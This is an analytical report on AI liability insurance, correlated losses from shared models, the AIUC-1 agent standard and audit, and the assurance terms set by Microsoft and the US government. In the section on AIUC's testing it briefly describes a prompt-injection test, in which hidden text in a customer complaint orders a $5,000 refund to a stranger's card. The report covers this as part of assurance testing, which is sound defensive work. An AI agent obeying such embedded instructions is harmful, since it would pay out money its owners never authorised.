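| 0.1 | $31.6 million | 316% | 315% |
| 1 | $99.5 million | 995% | 995% |

Insurance normally works because an insurer's results become steadier as it adds customers whose losses are independent. Even a correlation of 0.01 between customers' losses removes nearly all of this benefit. If all the customers used the same AI model, signing up 99,000 more would hardly make the insurer's results steadier.

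The insurer must also have enough money to pay claims in the bad year. Suppose investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk. If losses were independent, $20 million in premiums and capital would cover claims in almost every year, and the insurer could charge each customer about $10,700 before running costs. To cover $1 billion in claims from a shared fault, it would have to charge each customer about $83,000. Premiums would then bring in $83 million, and investors would want $73 million a year for providing the other $917 million. Few customers would pay $83,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

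A large reinsurer could charge less, because the same capital could also back earthquake and hurricane policies that are unlikely to need it in the same year. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once.

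If an audit halved the chance of the shared fault, the expected loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million, which would easily justify spending $1 million on the audit. But the worst case would still cost $1 billion. The insurer could limit that loss by capping its total payment for any one fault at, say, $100 million, but each customer would then receive only a tenth of what it had lost. The insurer could also limit its losses by turning away new customers who used a model that too many of its existing customers already used, which might encourage companies to use a wider range of models.

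### How frontier developers insure themselves

Frontier developers buy standard corporate policies such as general liability and cyber insurance, but insurers doubt that they can cover everything the developers might owe. In October 2025, Insurance Journal relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the matter said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case, partly from its own funds, according to EconoFact.

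Anthropic warned in its 2026 IPO filing that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also said it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but brokers and insurers describe the same shortage. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo insures AI, told Hindustan Times that the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover that nobody sold. Nick Studer of Marsh's brokerage agreed that there was too little capacity but said this was changing.

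A developer that can insure only a small part of its possible losses would give up little by refusing an insurer's terms, which weakens the idea that the insurer could force it to accept an audit. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, or creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. A captive can order an audit, but its owner could overrule it. Outsiders would regain some influence if the captive bought reinsurance, because the reinsurer could ask for the audit.

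A small policy can still be valuable to the developer. According to Hindustan Times, insurers sell specialty policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and will accept some of it. A developer preparing to sell shares might accept an audit for that reason alone. The reassurance could be misleading, though, because an insurer with $50 million at stake has examined the developer only closely enough to protect that amount, while the harm could run into billions.

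*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments that they could not properly assess. According to an OECD report it cites, these guarantees made the investments look safer and helped spread them around the world. Insurance for AI would carry the same danger if buyers treated a policy as proof that a model was safe.

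### Do exclusions lead to audits?

In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) argues that exclusions could make AI safer. Companies that had to bear the losses themselves would choose safer systems, and developers would then have a reason to agree on safety standards that would persuade insurers to cover AI again. She cites cyber insurance as a precedent, where insurers' nervousness led to better security.

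Cyber insurers spread multi-factor authentication by making it a condition of cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends the same approach for AI. Insurers would require practices such as testing, documentation and incident response plans, and would charge careful companies less. The cyber precedent is weaker than it looks, because neither the conditions nor the lower premiums can influence a customer that has lost its cover altogether.

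An exclusion can remove an insurer's financial reason to pay for an audit. In the earlier example, an audit would halve the chance of a fault that costs each of 1,000 customers $1 million. An insurer covering all of them would save $5 million a year in expected claims, so it could pay for a $1 million audit by itself. If the insurer excludes the loss, each customer would save only $5,000 a year, and 200 of them would have to join together to pay for the audit. A large bank with much more to lose might still demand an audit on its own, but most small companies could not.

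However, if an insurer had covered AI risks without ever asking about them, an exclusion takes cover away from the policyholder but does not reduce scrutiny of the developer. Exclusions are more likely to lead to audits if customers notice them and can buy the cover back from an insurer that tests the system. HSB's policy and others like it make this possible for some companies. But many companies may overlook an exclusion at renewal because, according to AI Central, it arrives as an endorsement with no separate notice of reduced protection.

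As with multi-factor authentication, researchers could use staggered renewal dates to find out which effect is stronger. They could compare companies whose policies gained an exclusion in January with similar companies not due to renew until July. If the first group had asked its AI suppliers for more test results or audits than the second by June, the exclusion would be a likely cause. If the first group went without cover instead, the exclusion would have moved the risk without reducing it.

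### Insurers as regulators, and who pays for a catastrophe

An exclusion takes effect when a policy renews, without a parliamentary vote or an inspector. AI Central argues that insurers could therefore regulate AI faster than governments, and across borders. Riedenstein doubts that insurers could replace governments. She cites Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, who warns that relying on insurers could hurt small European companies, most of which use AI built by others. If insurance became too expensive, these companies might stop using AI even where it was safe enough. Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm that nobody can sue over.

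Lawmakers therefore influence how much insurers do to prevent harm. The US Congress has not settled who is liable for harm from frontier AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Some people in government and the industry oppose shielding developers from lawsuits because they believe the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage risks properly. A shield would also leave a developer's liability insurer with fewer claims to prevent, and so less reason to pay for an audit. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, which removes one possible source of pressure in the EU.

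Trout expects his proposed mutual to need compulsory insurance, which would give the insurer more leverage because developers could no longer reject its conditions and operate uninsured. But if the law required each developer to carry $100 billion of cover, none could comply, because insurers don't have that much capacity. A requirement of only $10 million would leave insurers with too little at stake to bother with a serious audit.

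Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have called for the US government to provide a backstop, paying losses above a certain level so that private insurers could offer cover without risking bankruptcy. Such a backstop could leave insurers with too little at stake to justify paying for an audit. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance a year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its insurer pays the first $1 billion. The expected yearly loss is $100 million, of which the insurer bears $1 million and the government $99 million. An audit that halved the chance of disaster would save the insurer $500,000, so it would not spend $1 million on one. The government would save $49.5 million, so it would have good reason to make an audit a condition of the backstop and to choose the auditor itself.

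## AIUC-1: a standard, an audit and an insurance policy for AI agents

Few insurers require an outside audit before they cover AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that has donated to AVERI, sells insurance together with a standard and an audit. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). Its customers are companies that make or use AI agents, systems that can take actions such as issuing refunds with little human oversight.

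The standard, AIUC-1, lists the safeguards an agent should have. The audit checks whether the agent has them and whether they withstand attack. The insurance pays if the agent causes certain kinds of harm, such as leaking customers' personal data or misquoting tax rules, and its price is meant to reflect how safe the agent is. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares this to car insurance, which costs less for a car with airbags. He also hopes customers will ask for AIUC-1 as they ask for SOC 2. If they do, a certificate could help a vendor win sales as well as save on insurance.

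### The 51 requirements

AIUC attached the standard to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 filing with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard's July 15, 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas. The examples in the table are for a hypothetical customer-service agent that answers shoppers' emails and can refund up to $200.

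| Area | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Never show one customer's data to another |
| Security | 10 | Resist instructions that an attacker hides in an email |
| Safety | 12 | Avoid offensive replies and medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Avoid inventing a refund policy |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs, and name the person who approves changes |
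| Society | 2 | Refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Six of the 51 call for outside testing at least every three months. These tests cover attacks on the agent, harmful answers, answers outside its purpose, risks specific to the customer, invented facts, and misuse of its tools. Most of the others call for a policy, a record or a technical safeguard.

Some safeguards that a buyer might expect are optional, including a system that flags high-risk answers for human review and a way for users to stop the agent while it is working. For the refund agent, the standard calls for limits on transactions and a log of every action, but human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary measure. A buyer who wants a person to approve each large refund should therefore write that into the contract.

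AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it added controls for agents that speak, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. Two requirements in the July release matter most for agents that write software. Under A008, the vendor should stop passwords and access keys from leaking, for example by scanning the agent's code for them before saving it. Under B010, the agent should favour secure ways of writing code. It might check that a software package it recommends exists, because an attacker could publish malicious code under a name the agent had invented.

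B010 requires safeguards that promote secure code, which is weaker than requiring the code to be secure. None of the six testing requirements mentions security flaws in generated code. The quarterly tests would cover such flaws if a vendor listed them among its own high-risk outputs, but a buyer would need to see that list to know.

### From scope to certificate

The vendor of the refund agent first decides what the certificate will cover. Companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard. But Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and that the vendor chooses which agent to certify. A vendor could certify its refund agent and leave out a riskier one that changes customers'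 bank details. AIUC proposed a definition of an agent in its filing, so it could easily add one to the standard.

AIUC's staff then compare the vendor's safeguards with the requirements and help the vendor fix any gaps. The vendor might have to write a plan for what to do if the agent starts giving harmful answers, or name someone who must approve any switch to a different AI model. The whole assessment usually takes four to eight weeks.

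Next, an auditor chosen by the vendor checks the evidence. It reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that conducts these audits. For the refund agent, the auditor could confirm the $200 limit in the settings and check the logs for any larger refunds that went through.

AIUC runs the technical tests itself. A tester might send the agent a complaint containing hidden text that orders a $5,000 refund to a stranger's card. This attack, called prompt injection, works if the agent treats text it reads as an instruction. The tester might also try to make the agent reveal another shopper's address or promise compensation the shop does not offer.

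Mindgard puts the number of test scenarios at more than 5,000, though many are variations on the same attack. UiPath, which makes automation software, reports more than 2,000 for its own products. If an agent passed 2,000 tests chosen at random from the attacks it would face, a buyer could be 95% confident that it would fail less than 0.15% of the time. An agent that faced 100,000 attacks a year could still fail up to 150 times. In practice the bound would be less reliable, because attackers will look for methods that the tests left out. The published requirements set no pass mark, so it is unclear whether an agent must pass every test.

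AIUC reviews the auditor's report and issues the certificate, which lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months. The quarterly tests are an improvement on SOC 2 and the yearly card-security assessment, since an agent can change greatly in a year. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results too.

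Mindgard found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails a quarterly test. AIUC could withdraw the certificate at once or give the vendor time to fix the fault. The difference matters to a bank already using the agent, particularly if nobody has to tell the bank about the failure.

Once certified, the vendor can buy insurance, but it does not have to.

### What is public about the results

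According to Mindgard, the AI voice company ElevenLabs was the first company to be certified and bought the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1. UiPath was certified later, as was Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors. The accounting-software company BlackLine announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

Some of these companies have a stake in the standard's success. UiPath is a founding technical contributor to AIUC-1, and Fieldguide's software supports AIUC-1 audits. Their involvement may have made the standard more practical, but it makes their praise weak evidence.

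The assessment firm Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 and audited UiPath and Fieldguide. Sensiba announced full accreditation in November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. BSI, a certification company, also advertises audits of an applicant's policies and controls for AIUC-1 in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

More accounting firms may soon offer the audit. In October, AIUC and the AICPA, which publishes the SOC 2 criteria, announced a joint certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A vendor that already pays for a SOC 2 report could add AIUC-1's tests of its agent to an audit its customers know. But the joint certification could also have SOC 2's weaknesses if firms compete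 to offer the quickest combined report.

AIUC publishes the requirements, the evidence that auditors look for and a change log. That lets outsiders criticise the standard in detail, but not judge its results. AIUC does not appear to have published how many applicants pass, how individual agents scored, what the insurance costs, how much it covers or how many policyholders have made claims. Certification has no list price either.

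The pass rate would be useful but hard to interpret. If AIUC passed nearly every applicant, as the food auditor Primus Labs did, it might be lenient, or its staff might have helped applicants fix their faults before the final tests. Publishing agents' first scores as well as their final ones would help buyers tell which.

### Whether the discount pays for the audit

AIUC has not published a standard discount for certified agents, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a vendor pays $200,000 a year for insurance and a certificate would reduce the premium by 15%, or $30,000. If the yearly audit cost $50,000, the vendor would lose $20,000 a year, before counting staff time spent fixing gaps.

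The discount alone would pay for the audit only if the premium were at least $333,000 or the discount at least 25%. Covering the audit this way would be even harder for a smaller vendor, because the cost of an audit does not fall in proportion to the premium.

The certificate would therefore have to help the vendor win sales. If the vendor makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, $50,000 of extra sales would make up the missing $20,000, and one large customer could easily bring in more than that. Zeltser likewise considers buyers' requests the clearest reason to seek certification.

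Winning sales could therefore be a stronger incentive than cheaper insurance, which weakens the comparison with airbags. As with SOC 2, a vendor that mainly wants to satisfy purchasing departments has little reason to prefer a demanding audit.

ElevenLabs' Limebear compares AIUC-1 to both the payment-card security standard and SOC 2 in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. SOC 2 is the closer match, because AIUC can't force companies to comply as the card networks can, and depends on enough buyers asking for its certificate.

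The discount also has to make financial sense for the insurer. If it expects to pay out half of the $200,000 premium in claims, it breaks even on a $30,000 discount only if certification reduces expected claims by 30%. There is no public evidence that it does. AIUC is well placed to find out, because it has the test results and a role in the insurance. If the insured agents that did worst in its tests also led to more claims, that would suggest the tests detect risks that matter to insurers. AIUC could publish this comparison without naming customers.

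### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more when more companies seek its certificate, so it has a reason to make the standard attractive to vendors and to avoid failing them.

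Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also notes that AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, can get accreditation from a separate body. An AIUC-1 auditor who found the technical tests too easy would have to criticize the company that accredits it.

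AIUC adds to the problem by advising vendors on how to fix their safeguards and then testing the result. The food standard SQF barred its auditors from consulting for the companies they audited, and Jensen Farms shows why. The farm's owners said they replaced their cooling equipment after an auditor criticised it, and his firm then scored their packing plant at 96%. Unless different people do the advising and the testing at AIUC, an employee who has recommended a filter may likewise be reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work.

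Putting several roles in one company also has advantages. Unlike a SOC 2 customer, AIUC receives the reports on every certified agent, so it could notice if an auditor copied the same conclusions into hundreds of them. It also runs the attacks itself, so an auditor cannot invent those results. Before granting Sensiba full accreditation, AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which is more supervision than the clients of many SOC 2 firms could arrange.

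AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent fails. This would be a good answer if AIUC paid the claims itself, like the boiler insurer Hartford. But AIUC is reportedly not a licensed insurer. Mindgard, citing unidentified media reports, says that AIUC designs and prices the policies, while a partner insurer issues them and pays the claims. It names Beazley as one partner. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums and may earn more when claims are low.

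How much AIUC loses after a claim would then depend on the terms of its commission, which are not public. Suppose it sells 100 policies at $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million, and keeps a 20% commission, or $4 million. The partner expects to pay $10 million in claims and $2 million in other costs, which would leave a profit of $4 million. AIUC also receives a fifth of that profit, or $800,000.

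If one certified agent then causes an unexpected $5 million claim, the profit disappears, so AIUC loses its $800,000 share and the partner bears the other $4.2 million. A second claim of that size in the same year would cost the partner another $5 million and AIUC nothing. If AIUC had no share in the profit, even the first claim would not reduce its commission for that year.

In later years, the partner insurer could still demand stricter tests, cut AIUC's commission or end the arrangement, and AIUC might struggle to find another insurer. A widely reported failure by a certified agent would also damage the certificate's reputation while AIUC was trying to establish it. These incentives are real, but any company that sells certificates has a reputation to lose, and the rating agencies had one too. The partner insurer has a more direct reason to want honest tests, so its right to inspect or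 independently repeat them would be a better safeguard than AIUC's exposure.

The reply also applies only to certified companies that buy AIUC's insurance. If a vendor gets the certificate but insures itself elsewhere, or not at all, AIUC gets the certification business without having to pay any claims. AIUC could partly answer this criticism by publishing the share of certified agents that its policies cover.

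Even when the vendor buys the policy, AIUC and its partner lose nothing directly from harm above the policy's limit or harm for which nobody is legally liable. Large policies are not yet available. Trout and colleagues argue that AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

AIUC discloses in its filing that it has a commercial interest in outside audits. It recommends that banks be free to use other frameworks, and warns that relying on a few auditors or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". This could happen if AIUC-1 became the only certificate that buyers asked for, because a flaw in AIUC's tests could then leave thousands of agents with the same undetected weakness.

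### The model beneath the agent

The refund agent combines the vendor's own work with a frontier model rented from a developer, and AIUC tests the two together. If the agent refuses to send money to a stranger, the reason may be the model's training, the vendor's filter or the $200 limit in the payment system. A buyer of that agent may not care which one worked. But another company could use the same model without the filter or the limit, so the result is weak evidence about the model itself.

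The agent's job also limits what the tests can reveal. A refund agent does not need to write malicious software, and its vendor may block any conversation that is not about shopping. The underlying model might still be able to help a skilled attacker break into a hospital's computers. The tests that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-1, the lowest AI Assurance Level, would check for such abilities with the safety filters switched off.

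AIUC-1 addresses these dangers mainly through its two requirements on society, F001 on cyberattacks and F002 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results and its description of its safeguards. The standard lists blocking dangerous requests in the agent itself as optional. The vendor could therefore satisfy both requirements largely with documents that the developer wrote, and an outside auditor would check that the documents exist but would not repeat the tests.

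Zeltser warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas. The criticism is stronger for society, because the July release calls for quarterly outside tests of harmful answers in the safety area, while the society requirements F001 and F002 call for no outside testing.

Under another requirement, E006, the vendor must assess its model supplier, mainly on how it handles data, security and compliance. A vendor could do this without learning whether the model's developer had ignored its own safety policy, hidden a bad result or trained a more dangerous model for internal use. It would be unreasonable to expect a small software company to find out, since it has no access to the developer's records.

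The gap matters to the insurer as well as to society, because agents that each passed their own tests could still cause correlated losses if they shared a model. Certifying more agents would not reduce this risk, and could increase it if buyers felt safer and used the agents for more important work.

AIUC points out in its filing that an audit of the model could not replace the audit of the agent either. It therefore recommends separate checks at each level. Banks would examine the agents they use, while authorities and the industry would seek better disclosure from AI providers and arrange shared audits of those providers.

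AIUC could bring some of this about through its own standard. If F001 and F002 required an independent audit of the model developer instead of the developer's own results, every vendor seeking a certificate would have to ask its developer for an audit. A single vendor could do little if the developer refused, but a developer whose model kept all its customers from getting certified would risk losing them to an audited rival. The requirement would also be risky for AIUC, because if no leading developer agreed to an audit, no agent built on their models could qualify and AIUC would have nothing to sell. AIUC could avoid this by making the audit optional at first and marking the certificates of agents built on audited models, so that buyers could choose those agents.

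## What companies and governments that buy AI ask of suppliers

A certificate such as AIUC-1 helps a vendor only if customers ask for it. Most contracts between companies are private, but Microsoft and the US government publish terms for their AI suppliers. Both ask how suppliers manage AI and protect data, but neither appears to require an independent test of whether a model is dangerous.

### Microsoft's supplier rules

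Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to provide outside assurance. A supplier can submit a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, or hire an assessor to check its compliance with Microsoft's own AI requirements. The previous edition (2025) called for the certificate when a supplier's AI had a "sensitive use", such as credit scoring or medical diagnosis.

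The current rule applies to companies that develop AI systems and companies that install or run them for Microsoft. Its examples include large language models and general-purpose models, so, as worded, it would cover a frontier developer that supplied a model to Microsoft.

Microsoft enforces the rule through its purchasing software. A supplier has 90 days to complete its yearly self-attestation, and programme staff cannot extend the deadline. If the supplier misses it, its status changes from Green to Red and the software blocks new orders. A new supplier cannot start work until it has finished the process, according to the programme's web page, *SSPA*. Blocking orders is a milder penalty than ending a contract, but a more believable one, because no Microsoft manager has to decide to impose it. Visa, by contrast, hesitated to expel Heartland because shops depended on it.

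The AI requirements are mostly about preparation and disclosure. Microsoft (2026) asks suppliers for a plan that states how quickly they could switch off a faulty feature or return to an earlier version of the system. Suppliers must assess risks such as bias and security flaws, record failures, and document their defences against known attacks, including prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. They must also tell Microsoft when the system's functions change or they learn something new about its safety. If evidence shows that the system is unfit for one of its intended uses, they must fix it, withdraw that use or retire the system.

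The 2026 edition no longer requires suppliers to carry out red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to fix what they find before release. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) lists this among the removed requirements. Suppliers must still document their defences, but red teaming could have revealed more, because a document can describe a safety filter that nobody has seriously tried to break. Schellman sells these assessments, so if anything it would gain from stricter rules.

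The supplier chooses and pays the assessor. Microsoft offers a list of preferred firms, but according to Schellman it no longer requires suppliers to use one of them for the AI requirements. The assessor gives its conclusions in a letter that must not mention any unmet requirement, so the supplier has to correct every fault before submitting it. This gives suppliers a strong reason to fix problems, but a supplier that began with 40 faults submits the same letter as one that began with none, so Microsoft cannot tell from the letter which is more likely to lapse before the next assessment.

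### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate decides which of its products and departments the certificate will cover. A certifier then checks whether the company manages AI in those areas as the standard requires. This includes assessing risks and effects on people, controlling data quality, and managing AI systems from design to retirement.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants. It decides that it can accept the software rejecting up to 5% of qualified applicants, records its reasons and checks the rate every month. A competitor does the same with a limit of 1%. Both could be certified, because the certifier judges how each company manages the risk. An employer that compared only the certificates would not learn that one product may reject five times as many qualified applicants as the other.

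One of Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Its scope is how Microsoft runs the service, so a customer who wants to know how OpenAI tested those models before release would need evidence from OpenAI.

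The best argument for the standard is that it saves time. Synthesia, which makes videos with AI avatars, was certified in 2024. In *Audits, not essays*, its head of corporate affairs, Alexandru Voica, recalls that customers used to question the company's lawyers and security staff for months before buying. He says certification made purchases significantly faster, because purchasing departments already understand ISO standards and send fewer questionnaires of their own. He gives no figures, and his company has an interest in promoting its certificate, but the claim is plausible. A buyer with 30 possible vendors could use the certificate to rule out those with no process for handling AI, then spend its time testing the products of the rest.

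Synthesia's history also shows the limits of checking a company's procedures. In 2022, state actors used its software to make disinformation videos that its content moderation failed to stop. The company then banned news-like and political videos from non-enterprise accounts and let NIST try to break its safeguards. These measures dealt directly with the failure, and a buyer worried about the same misuse would learn more from NIST's results than from the certificate. Voica limits his argument to companies that build products on AI models, and says frontier developers may need different rules.

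A certificate can be more useful if the company also publishes details of its controls. Om_Vaiti (2025), writing for Microsoft, describes a Cloud Security Alliance programme that combines ISO/IEC 42001 certification with documents in a public registry. Customers can compare the controls that companies say they use, but still cannot see how well those controls work.

### Other buyers and demands for insurance

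Dubai Holding, an investment company, also publishes guidance for suppliers. Its *Service Provider Due Diligence Guidance* suggests evidence such as policy extracts, system diagrams and relevant certificates. The company's reviewers compare written policies with actual practice, which is more demanding than collecting certificates. But the supplier provides the evidence, so it can leave out unfavorable information.

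*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) summarises a report by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, which found that demand for outside assessment of AI is well below what is needed. Many companies do not know what could go wrong with their AI, or that they can hire someone independent to check it. Developers worry about showing outsiders their models and documents. The report recommends that governments favour independently checked AI when they buy, and eventually require the checks.

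Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and assessments. His colleague Phil Dawson describes much stronger demand for insurance. In *Covering AI*, Dawson (2026) says Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, now require AI vendors to insure themselves against risks such as biased decisions, invented facts and copyright claims. They often require cover of more than 10 million per claim. He quotes a clause from a Fortune 100 company that requires the amount to satisfy the customer.

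Dawson's evidence comes from contracts that Armilla's clients and contacts provided. Vendors are much more likely to approach an AI insurer if a customer demands AI insurance, so these contracts would show strong demand even if such clauses were rare. The contracts do show that some large buyers require AI insurance, but finding out how many would require counting AI clauses in a random sample of supplier contracts.

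The two accounts are compatible, because a buyer can demand insurance without demanding an audit. Insurance pays the buyer after a failure, and an outside check happens beforehand only if the insurer wants one. Armilla says it reviews vendors' controls and assessments before insuring them. It also sells assessments and certifications, which creates some of the same conflicts of interest as AIUC's several roles.

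Some of the other terms Dawson reports are stricter than anything in Microsoft's guide. They give the customer access to training data, the model's design and test programmes until two years after the contract ends. A vendor that rents a frontier model does not have the model's training data. It might sign anyway to win the sale, and the customer could then claim breach of contract but still would not get the data.

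### The US government's terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of US government agencies, put a new clause for large language models into effect on October 19, 2026. It did so through a temporary change to its purchasing rules, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

Suppliers may not train models on government data without permission, and must keep that data separate from other customers'. They must let people oversee the system and intervene. If an AI agent works in several steps, the supplier must make a summary of the recorded steps available. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that suppliers have 72 hours to report security incidents that may affect government data. They must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of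 it. This could discourage suppliers from checking their own compliance, since they only have to report violations they know about.

The GSA's AI contracting clause does not appear to require an independent safety audit. According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the main supplier must investigate the subcontractors that handle government data, but it can rely on the subcontractors' own statements and on existing audits or certificates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might therefore serve as evidence.

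GSA narrowed its demands as it revised them. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant to cover all contracts for AI capabilities. It would also have made suppliers disclose how they trained their models and their systems' limitations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). After industry criticism, GSA published a second draft in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that its duties would have flowed down to every company in the model's supply chain.

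The final clause applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The duties now flow down to companies that handle government data, so they may not cover a developer whose model runs entirely on another company's computers. Such a developer would know the most about the model's dangers even though it never handles the data.

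### How a voluntary test could become compulsory

The government could also use its purchasing power to get frontier models tested. An executive order signed around the start of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

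Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that purchasing could make the scheme compulsory anyway. An agency could refuse bids from developers that had not taken part, or it could give participants a higher score. If ten of the 100 available points were for taking part, a developer that stayed out and scored 82 would lose to a participant that scored 76 on everything else, for a total of 86. The losing developer would probably take part next time, even though no rule required it.

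The requirement could then spread beyond companies that sell to the government. Tillipman cites an Energy Department clause on "unbiased AI" that applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, a contractor that certifies its compliance risks a False Claims Act case if its AI supplier doesn't meet the requirement, so it has good reason to impose the same terms on that supplier. Private buyers may also adopt the government's standard. After Congress required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities could use, other large buyers began asking vendors for the same evidence of accessibility.

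Developers have reason to take the government's wishes seriously. Earlier in 2026, a contract dispute with Anthropic led the government to label the company a supply-chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but other developers had seen that the government was willing to impose them.

Tillipman gives two precedents for voluntary schemes becoming requirements. FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to agencies and was later written into law. Her other example is the Pentagon's CMMC scheme, but the Pentagon suspended the scheme's outside checks less than three weeks after her article appeared. The security standard remained, which supports her claim that purchasing can make a standard compulsory, but the suspension shows that the government may give up outside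 checks when suppliers object to the cost. GSA's retreat from its first draft is further evidence of this.

The scheme as designed would be of little use to private buyers and insurers, because they cannot see the benchmark. The NSA's label means that a model is capable enough to need special handling, so a bank would be wrong to take it as a sign of safety. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, but proposes that the government publish its methods, accredit outside assessors and keep only the classified threats in a confidential annex. Buyers would then know what a result meant without seeing the questions.

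### An audit clause, line by line

A private buyer can write its own requirement. The clause below is for a hypothetical bank buying a customer-service assistant that a small vendor built on a frontier developer's model. The last column is a rough judgement of what the vendor could deliver in late 2026.

| Subject | Wording | Could the vendor meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | The auditor shall test each claim in Schedule A on the model version named there. | Yes, for claims about its own product |
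| Assurance level | The model's developer shall have a current audit at AAL-1, and at AAL-2 from 2029. | AAL-1 only if the developer agrees; AAL-2 probably not yet |
| Auditor independence | The bank shall draw the auditor by lot from an agreed list. The vendor shall pay a fixed fee in advance. | Yes for the product; few auditors could examine the developer |
| Report access | The auditor shall send the bank the full report, including faults since fixed. | Yes for the product; the developer might offer only a summary |
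| Model changes | The vendor shall give 30 days' notice of a new model version. The auditor shall repeat the affected tests before the bank switches. | Only if the old version stays available |
| Flow-down | The vendor shall obtain the same commitments from the developer. | Rarely |
| Remedy | After a serious failure, the bank may stop using and paying for the product until it passes a new test. | Yes |

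Schedule A needs claims that an auditor could show to be false. "The assistant is safe" is too vague. "The assistant reveals one customer's data to another in fewer than one in 1,000 hostile tests" is better, and the auditor can work out from it how many tests to run. About 3,000 tests without a failure, chosen at random from the attacks the schedule describes, would give 95% confidence in that claim. The schedule might also include a claim about the developer, such as that it ran every test its safety policy required before releasing the model. Only an auditor with access to the developer's records could check that.

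The line on report access corrects a weakness in Microsoft's rule. A vendor that fixed 40 faults last month may deserve the contract, but the bank should know about the faults so it can recheck those areas.

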